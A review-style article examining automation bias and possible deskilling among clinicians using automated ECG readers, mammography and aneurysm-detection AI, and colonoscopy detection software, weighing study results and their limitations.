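Recent error rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) compared one machine's readings with those of cardiologists for 526 adults with heart complaints. About 39 per cent of the machine's readings contained a mistake. The rate was 46 per cent for people aged 60 or over and 32 per cent for younger people. False findings and missed findings were about equally common, and some readings had both. These figures include minor faults as well as dangerous ones. The machine missed signs of ischaemia in 43 people, about 8 per cent of the total.

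Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, studied 159,630 computer readings from a Los Angeles hospital. Physicians changed the wording of 31.3 per cent of them overall, but this share fell from 42.2 per cent in 2011–12 to 18.4 per cent in 2023. They deleted 44.6 per cent of the software's reports of an anterior infarct (heart attack damage to the front wall of the heart).

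Newer versions of the software may explain that fall, or physicians may have come to trust the software and so changed fewer readings. The records can't show which happened. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7 per cent of readings, while those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5 per cent. The less experienced group may have missed errors that their seniors would have caught, or their seniors may have been fussier about wording.

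### Newer AI readers

Most of these machines follow rules that engineers wrote. Newer programs learn from large collections of past ECGs, and *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that emergency departments now use them for triage. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, studied one in Busan, South Korea, where emergency physicians saw its output on alternate days over a year.

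The researchers first compared the AI with physicians who could not see its output, on 118 ECGs. Sixty showed STEMI, a type of heart attack that needs an artery reopened urgently. The AI missed two of the 60 and the physicians missed 19. Of the 58 ECGs without STEMI, the AI raised a false alarm on 14 and the physicians on nine. In ordinary use, a larger share of alarms would be false, because far fewer than half of ECGs show STEMI. If one patient in 20 had it, about five out of six of the AI's alarms would be false.

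Patients had their arteries reopened after an average of 40 minutes on days when physicians could see the AI's output, compared with 47 minutes on other days. Death rates were about the same. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and those who came on AI days had fewer other illnesses but more urgent triage ratings. The researchers also did not measure how often a false alarm led to an unnecessary procedure, so the study provides no estimate of automation bias.

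*Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings* (2025) compared a phone app with 76 health professionals, including paramedics, on eight ECGs. The app read all eight correctly. The professionals' accuracy ranged from 92 per cent on one common type of heart attack down to 38 per cent on a blockage of the left main artery. Eight ECGs are too few to establish an error rate, and none of the professionals used the app, so this study also cannot show how often a wrong reading would mislead them. Researchers studying the newer programs have mostly tested whether the AI is more accurate than clinicians, and have much less often studied what clinicians do when the AI is wrong.

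### Help for non-specialists

On balance, computer readings help people who are not heart specialists. In the largest test, *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), 892 people read 30 ECGs unaided, then the same 30 in a new order with the computer's reading. Accuracy rose by 15.1 per cent and each ECG took 52 seconds less. Medical students gained the most, at 19.9 per cent, while nurses gained 16.2 per cent and even cardiology fellows gained 10.9 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the participants had received five hours of ECG training or less, according to GE Healthcare's *The future of algorithms for ECG interpretation*. Everyone read the unaided set first, so practice probably explains some of the improvement in accuracy and speed.

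Bittencourt argues that such a tool may be more useful in a remote emergency department with no cardiologist than in a large heart centre. Like the staff of that remote department, a combat medic has little specialist training and nobody nearby to ask.

In a screening trial among older people, reported in *Accuracy of diagnosing atrial fibrillation on electrocardiogram by primary care practitioners*, general practitioners detected 80 per cent of atrial fibrillation cases and the software detected 83 per cent. A doctor who simply copied the software would therefore have missed 17 per cent of cases. Together, the doctors and the software detected 92 per cent because they missed different patients, but they also raised false alarms for 9 per cent of people without the condition, compared with 1 per cent for the software alone. Doctors who see the printout before they look at the trace may judge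 it less independently, which commit-first interfaces are meant to prevent.

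## How do radiologists respond when the AI is wrong?

Wrong advice from software also misleads radiologists, who diagnose from medical images. In experiments with mammograms (breast X-rays), they were much less accurate when the software gave a wrong rating or failed to mark a cancer. In large screening programmes, however, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than radiologists without it. Both results can hold because AI is wrong far less often in ordinary screening than in experiments that researchers deliberately fill with errors.

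### Twenty-seven radiologists and 50 mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had in fact chosen the advice themselves. For each mammogram, the screen showed a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks, which guides what doctors do next. The radiologists then gave their own rating. The suggestion was right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

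The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category. The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
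|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was right, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists did about equally well. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still on fewer than half of the mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the study's bias score for those cases, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

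The advice was wrong on 30 per cent of these 40 mammograms, a far higher error rate than a working system would have. At that rate, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of about 62 per cent for the inexperienced group and 71 per cent for the very experienced. If only 5 per cent of the advice were wrong and the figures in the table still held, the two groups would score about 77 and 80 per cent.

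These figures might not hold in clinical practice. The ten correct suggestions at the start built trust before the first error, and a good system in daily use would build much more. But radiologists who noticed several errors among 40 mammograms may have grown warier than they would be at work. The ratings also had no consequences for any patient.

### How much of the gap is harm?

Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without advice. The fall in inexperienced radiologists' accuracy, from 79.7 per cent with correct advice to 19.8 per cent with wrong advice, therefore combines the help from one with the harm from the other. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 points if they would have rated half of the mammograms correctly unaided, and by 55 points if they would have rated 75 per cent correctly. In the Czech ECG experiment, which included an unaided round, correct advice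 accounted for most of a similar gap.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 aided readings, and in 93 of those (78 per cent) the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong unaided, so the wrong advice turned a right answer into a wrong one only 12 times. Without the unaided readings, the AI would have seemed to mislead pathologists in all 93 cases. Across the whole trial, 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right with AI and 32 changed from right to wrong.

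*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared radiography students' and professionals' answers before and after they saw AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by about 13 points, both overall and among students. On those figures, students would benefit overall from any AI that was right more than about 42 per cent of the time. However, all participants answered before seeing the feedback, which may have made them harder to mislead than Dratsch's radiologists, who saw the AI's suggestion from the start.

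### Cancers that the software does not mark

Radiologists faced this problem before modern AI, with older software called computer-aided detection (CAD) that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. The breast radiologist Pesapane recounts in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American regulators approved CAD, insurers paid for it and clinics adopted it widely, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit.

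By 2004, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues were testing how wrong output from computer-aided detection (CAD) affected mammogram readers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that in early experiments, wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had read correctly unaided. It also cites a large study of screening practice in which accuracy, measured as the chance that a reader finds a random cancer case more suspicious than a random healthy one, was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without. How people read alongside CAD may be part of the reason for this difference.

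The best recent evidence comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), which tested readers on real mistakes made by a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same mammograms with it six weeks later. The researchers had picked a set in which the AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

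On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI, or from about ten cancers to five or six. These were omission errors by experienced readers who had recognised many of the same cancers six weeks earlier.

On the 14 false alarms, the readers' median specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose from 21 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false finding unaided. With AI, only two did, although the software had put three marks on the images. The highest score on those marks was 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

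Readers therefore recalled fewer women for further tests in both groups of cases. Because everyone did the AI round second, the study can't rule out that readers had become less willing to recall anyone. That change would lower sensitivity and raise specificity regardless of what the AI marked.

The eye-tracking results suggest that readers also searched a little less. On the missed cancers, their eyes settled on a new spot 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. But the 6 per cent drop in how often their eyes settled seems too small to explain why readers missed almost half of the cancers they had caught unaided. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

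AI marks can still help overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* used a larger set of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found that radiologists were more accurate with AI than without. Their gaze moved towards the lesions and away from the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This saves effort when the mark is on the cancer, but makes it easier to miss a cancer somewhere else. The AI alone did better than the radiologists using it, so they also rejected some good advice.

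### False alarms

The British readers handled false alarms well, but less experienced readers may not. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists in Munich to look for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst, on brain scans from 20 patients. Each radiologist read every scan once with a commercial AI system and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans, usually by flagging a harmless loop or widening in a blood vessel.

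The three inexperienced radiologists, all in their first year of reading brain scans, were the most affected. They rated 19 of 30 of these harmless spots as certainly normal when unaided, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked them. Their recommendations for a follow-up scan rose from 9 to 21. The three moderately experienced radiologists gave a "certainly normal" rating 18 times unaided and 14 times with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The three very experienced radiologists gave that rating 19 times both with and without AI.

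The inexperienced group also gained the most, finding 69 per cent of the aneurysms unaided and all of them with AI. Whether that gain is worth a dozen extra scans depends on how common aneurysms are. About 2 per cent of people have one, so in ordinary practice even an accurate system would raise more false alarms than true ones.

A radiologist may also act on a false alarm without believing it. Two of the nine said they would feel bound to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents read breast images alongside wrong AI risk estimates. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they put in the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. The false ECG readings of ischaemia had the same effect, changing treatment more than diagnosis.

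A second reader can catch some of these errors. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after either an AI system or another radiologist had marked them. Overall, these second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. Rejecting a false mark seems to be easier than finding an unmarked lesion.

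The second readers were also better at correcting the AI than at correcting colleagues. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. The second readers may have distrusted the AI more, or its errors may have been easier to spot. They rejected 63 per cent of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 per cent of those on harmless masses. Knowing whether a colleague or the AI had done the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6 to 19.1 per cent. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8 per cent, compared with 85.0 per cent when a colleague did), because the AI raised more false alarms. The second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks.

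A second reader adds less protection if both readers use the same AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, AI raised agreement among seven radiologists from 0.52 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Some of the increase would come from the AI's correct marks, but readers who follow the same software can also make the same mistake. When at least five of the seven contradicted the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 instances. That count excludes any cases where most of them accepted the AI's error.

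### Does experience protect?

Experience seems to protect radiologists against the AI's false alarms more than against findings the AI misses. The very experienced radiologists in Munich ignored the false marks, and those in Dratsch's study resisted wrong ratings better than their juniors. Yet the British readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, missed many more cancers when the AI had not marked them. This is probably because an expert can check a mark by looking at one spot but has to search the whole image when there is no mark.

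The evidence for this difference is limited. Dratsch's very experienced group had five people and Kim's had three. Taib and colleagues tested no inexperienced readers, who might have missed even more of the unmarked cancers. The British readers had little prior exposure to AI, and their response could change in either direction with daily use. Clauser, a breast radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

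Years of work are also an imperfect measure of skill at a particular task. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 general radiologists with a median of 19 years' experience and 35 breast specialists with a median of 11. With AI, the general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, close to the specialists' rate, according to *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), a release from the software's maker. The general radiologists' longer careers had not given them the specialists' skill. The researchers did not deliberately give either group wrong AI advice, so the study can't show which group would have resisted it better.

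People who resist wrong advice may also resist correct advice. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists made diagnoses from written findings of brain scans, with and without an AI model. Juniors changed 30.0 per cent of their diagnoses after seeing its output, and seniors changed 21.2 per cent. Across both groups, 81 per cent of the changes were from wrong to right. With an AI this accurate, a junior who changes an answer usually benefits, but the seniors' reluctance would be an advantage if the AI were wrong more often.

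Time pressure may make errors worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts abandoned their own correct judgment for wrong advice about 7 per cent of the time. The study found no increase in this under time pressure, perhaps because it had too few cases to detect one, but time pressure did seem to pull the experts' answers closer to the wrong advice.

### Screening trials

The strongest evidence that AI helps radiologists comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, as Sánchez reports, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to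 do.

Radiologists using AI could detect more cancers overall and still miss some because of it. The trial therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

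ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the interval-cancer result as a 12 per cent reduction. But the counts were 82 and 93, and the true effect could lie anywhere between a 35 per cent reduction and an 18 per cent increase. The trial supports the more modest conclusion that AI did not make interval cancers meaningfully more common. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so the result may not hold for beginners.

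MASAI measured the overall effect of AI, which can be good even if radiologists miss some cancers because of it. Suppose that 100 women have cancer, and the AI marks 85 of the cancers and misses 15. Unaided radiologists find 63 of the 85 and 11 of the 15, or 74 in all. With AI, they find 75 of the 85 but only 6 of the 15. The total rises to 81, even though radiologists miss five cancers that they would have found unaided. The numbers are invented, but the totals are close to MASAI's, and the loss on unmarked cancers is close to that in Taib's experiment. At these rates, AI would reduce the total only if it marked fewer than about 70 per cent of cancers.

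In an even larger study in Germany, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the AI.

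The German system showed an alert only after the radiologist had called a mammogram normal, and only if the AI rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and rejected more than half, so they were not simply following the software. They accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women whose alerts they accepted had cancer. The other radiologist reading the same mammogram might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

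The same system tagged the least suspicious mammograms as "normal" before anyone read them. Radiologists using the AI spent a median of 16 seconds on these and 30 seconds on mammograms with no tag. Among women with a "normal" tag, screening found 13 cancers per 100,000 when at least one of the two radiologists was using the AI and 23 when neither was. Omission errors would produce this pattern, but the rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers. Radiologists using the AI recalled slightly more of these women, which doesn't suggest careless reading.

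These benefits depend on the AI staying as accurate as it was in the trials. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI found more cancers than the first human reader did in past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to reset the threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases, because a radiologist who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice a gradual decline in accuracy.

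Another proposed safeguard is to show radiologists how reliable each AI reading is. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, describes one such system, which researchers presented in December 2026. It had a sensitivity of 93 per cent, and 94.6 per cent of its "normal" results were correct. Those figures don't show whether radiologists reject more of its mistakes when they can see the reliability rating. To find out, researchers would have to give radiologists the same wrong readings with and without the rating.

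## Do endoscopists get worse without AI after they have used it?

The evidence is mixed. After endoscopists at four Polish centres began using AI on some days, they found precancerous growths in fewer patients on the days without it than before they had AI. Studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline. All three studies measured performance without AI in real patients, so endoscopy (examining the gut with a camera on a flexible tube) has the most direct evidence on skill loss in medicine.

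In a colonoscopy, the endoscopist pushes a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with a high ADR are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so hospitals measure quality by ADR.

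### Boxes on a live video

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyses the video as the endoscopist works and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel lining. Some systems also sound an alert. The endoscopist decides whether the box contains a real polyp. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single colonoscopy misses about 26 per cent of adenomas. Some stay hidden behind folds in the bowel. Others appear on the screen but the endoscopist doesn't recognise them, and CADe can only help with these.

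In randomised trials, computer-aided detection (CADe) substantially raises the adenoma detection rate (ADR). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which the ADR was 44.7 per cent with CADe and 36.7 per cent without it. Gains in everyday practice can be smaller. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* compared 17,604 procedures and found an ADR of 29.5 per cent with AI and 27.3 per cent without. AI made no difference to the detection of advanced adenomas, the large or highly abnormal ones that are most likely to become cancer. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried CADe for three months, saw no significant benefit and did not keep it.

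CADe also changes how people look at the screen. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (2022), Troya, Fitting and colleagues showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 10 novices and 11 experienced endoscopy staff. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses and pressed a button when they saw a polyp. They watched each video twice, three weeks apart, once with CADe's boxes and once without. Seventeen videos contained one polyp each, and in the other 12 every box was a false alarm.

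The software marked polyps a median of 1.16 seconds after they appeared, but people were barely faster with its boxes (2.90 seconds) than without them (2.97 seconds). They found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way, which left almost no room for improvement. But they made more commission errors with the boxes, mistaking normal lining for a polyp a median of six times instead of four.

The median distance their eyes travelled also fell, from 249 to 233 centimetres across all the videos and from 369 to 330 in those without a polyp. Troya and colleagues suspect that people were waiting for a box to appear instead of searching, and they name deskilling as a possible result.

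Shorter eye travel isn't always a bad sign. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* linked slow eye movement to finding more adenomas, because people can miss a small growth when their gaze jumps across it. Where endoscopists look may matter more than how far their eyes travel. In a trial described in the American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, the ADR was 53.3 per cent when a system guided endoscopists' gaze towards the edges of the screen, and 39.2 per cent without guidance. CADe could therefore do harm if it kept endoscopists' eyes on the middle of the screen, but measuring how far their eyes travel can't show whether it does.

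The benefit of CADe may also fade during a working day. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their place in the endoscopist's daily schedule. In the first three procedures, the ADR was 49.9 per cent with CADe and 39.4 per cent without it. In the fourth to seventh, it was 39.9 per cent with CADe and 40.9 per cent without.

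General tiredness is an unlikely cause, because the unaided rate stayed steady. Huang and colleagues suspect alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after seeing many of them. But they did not report how endoscopists responded to individual alerts, and endoscopists who do seven procedures in a day may differ from those who do three. Even late in the day, endoscopists with CADe did about as well as those without it, so the software seems to have stopped helping them but not to have made them worse.

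### The fall in Poland

In August 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published the study that raised this concern, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. As Zhou explains, four Polish centres introduced CADe in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, whether the endoscopist used it depended on the date of the colonoscopy. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before CADe was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience.

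Their unaided ADR fell from 28.4 per cent in 795 colonoscopies to 22.4 per cent in 648. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.53 to 0.89.

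The endoscopists found about the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy, 0.062 before and 0.063 after. This is only mildly reassuring, because they found only about 90 in all, and the true rate could have risen or fallen by almost half without the study detecting it.

The share of women also fell, from 62 per cent of the earlier group to 55 per cent of the later one. This can't explain the fall in ADR, because men are more likely to have adenomas and a larger share of men should have raised it. Unrecorded differences between the groups could still have affected the ADR. Zhou also notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether the later patients who had an unaided colonoscopy were selected purely at random.

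Workload is another possible cause. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without CADe, rose from 795 to 1,382 after CADe arrived. Endoscopists with fuller schedules may have hurried. The paper does not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this. In Montreal, the unaided ADR did not decline through the day, which is weak evidence against tiredness as the cause, but months of crowded schedules may affect endoscopists differently from one long day.

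The results with AI also suggest that something besides skill may have changed. In the same three months, the Polish endoscopists' ADR with AI was 25.3 per cent (186 of 734 patients), according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. This was higher than their unaided rate at the time, but lower than the 28.4 per cent they had reached before they had AI. Since CADe usually raises the ADR in trials, the simplest explanation is that busier schedules or different patients lowered both rates. Deskilling could also have lowered both, if the endoscopists searched less carefully even with AI and the software did not make up for it. The samples are too small to tell which explanation is right, because chance could explain the difference between 25.3 per cent and either of the other two rates.

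If deskilling was the cause, some trials may have exaggerated the benefit of CADe, because an endoscopist who uses it for half of a trial's patients might do worse than usual with the other half. A six-point fall like the Polish one would account for most of the eight-point gain in the pooled trials. Budzyń and colleagues raised this possibility, but Zhou considers it hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's unaided group had used AI.

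In a later letter to the journal about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that when software reliably spots polyps, endoscopists may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. The letter calls this "skill reallocation" and considers it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. The steady rate of advanced adenomas fits this account, but no one has measured where the endoscopists' effort went.

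Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried in a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues. They read Troya's eye-tracking results as a sign that endoscopists look for the software's boxes instead of polyps, and so risk missing whatever the software misses. They were particularly concerned about serrated polyps, which can also lead to cancer but were not counted in the Polish ADR. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply that the effect could be larger for these polyps, because they take more mental effort to detect. They added that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive answers.

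### Three years without a decline in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the endoscopy rooms had CADe, and the centre divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. Endoscopists worked both with and without CADe throughout. The researchers matched patients who had CADe with similar patients who did not, which left 2,356 in each group.

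Okumura and colleagues tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far an endoscopist's results are above or below a target. If endoscopists were losing skill, the total for their unaided procedures would gradually worsen. The study found no such decline. Endoscopists who had an ADR of at least 25 per cent before CADe arrived got better at unaided detection, and those below 25 per cent showed no significant change.

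*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, the journal that published the study, called it "the first robust evidence" that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists. It also noted that the study covered a single centre, left out beginners and had developers of the CADe system on its team. The editorial wrongly described the Polish fall as greatest among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 in Poland were experienced, and the researchers had too few procedures to compare individuals.

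The Japanese study had no comparison group of endoscopists who went without CADe for three years. Endoscopists may improve with practice over that time, so the weaker group's steady results could reflect a gain from practice offset by a loss from relying on AI. The stronger group might also have improved more without CADe.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) reports that, in the same data, endoscopists without CADe found more invasive cancers and more high-grade adenomas, which are close to becoming cancer. Henry and East suggested that CADe's boxes distract endoscopists with trivial growths.

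Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small. In two groups of 2,356 patients, endoscopists found 79 high-grade adenomas without CADe and 72 with it, and 31 invasive cancers without it and 16 with it. The counts of high-grade adenomas are nearly the same, but the reply also gives them as 4.6 and 3.0 per cent, which look further apart. Those percentages don't fit the number of patients, but they would make sense as shares of all the adenomas found. CADe would then lower the percentage just by adding small adenomas to the total.

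The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, though it is based on only 47 cases. According to the reply, these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so CADe was unlikely to affect whether endoscopists saw them. Okumura's team thinks the patients more likely differed in ways the matching missed. That may be right, but it also weakens the reassuring result, because unrecorded changes in the patients over three years could have hidden a decline in unaided performance.

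### Before, during and after CADe in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Each endoscopist aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before using CADe, 100 with it and 100 after it was removed. Together they did 5,013 between November 2021 and June 2025. Six of the endoscopists were experienced, with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies, and seven were inexperienced, with between 100 and 1,000.

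The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. They used this measure instead of the ADR because Norway's national register records it without waiting for laboratory results.

| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After removal | Odds after removal compared with before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
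| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Only the inexperienced endoscopists improved significantly with CADe, and neither group's rate after CADe was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. The inexperienced group seems to have kept more than half of its gain mostly because its members' shares of the colonoscopies changed. The three with the lowest starting rates did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so they barely affected the group's average. The odds ratio of 1.03 accounts for this change.

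Individual endoscopists' detection rates changed in both directions after they used CADe. One experienced endoscopist's rate fell from 36.1 to 28.5 per cent, and another's rose from 14.3 to 27.7 per cent. Each person did at most a few hundred procedures in each phase, so chance could produce changes this large.

The experienced endoscopists' steady results are less reassuring because CADe had not helped them to begin with. Some of the endoscopists found its sound alerts disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced ones may have been less willing to rely on it. An endoscopist who pays little attention to CADe's boxes is unlikely to do much worse without them. The study is therefore weaker evidence about experts who do depend on CADe.

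The Norwegian measure could also have hidden a loss of skill. CADe mainly helps endoscopists find small adenomas. In one trial that Sánchez reviewed, most of the gains came from adenomas under 10 mm, including many of 5 mm or less. If endoscopists who are used to CADe miss more of the smallest growths without it, the Polish ADR would fall but the Norwegian measure might not.

By the last phase, the median age of the inexperienced group's patients had risen from 56 to 61, and the share with inflammatory bowel disease had fallen from 26 to 15 per cent. Endoscopists in the study found polyps more often in older patients and less often in those with the disease, so both changes should have raised the group's detection rate. The group had also gained about 17 months of practice on average. Together, these changes could have concealed a modest loss of skill.

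### How far the studies disagree

The three studies measured different things at different times.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experts | High and low detectors, no novices | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Time covered | About 6 months | 3 years | About 3½ years |
| Use of AI when researchers measured unaided work | On other days | In other rooms | None |
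| What they counted | Patients with an adenoma | Patients with an adenoma | Patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Change in unaided detection | Fell by 6 points | No decline | No significant change |

A 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. But the results for experienced endoscopists in Poland and Norway are compatible. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.53 to 0.89 in the Polish study and 0.76 to 1.12 in the Norwegian one, so a true odds ratio of 0.8 would fit both. That would mean a fall from about 28 to 24 per cent. The Norwegian study makes a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely among its own endoscopists, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

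### A passing lapse or a lost skill

Timing may explain the rest of the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear some time after endoscopists stop using CADe.

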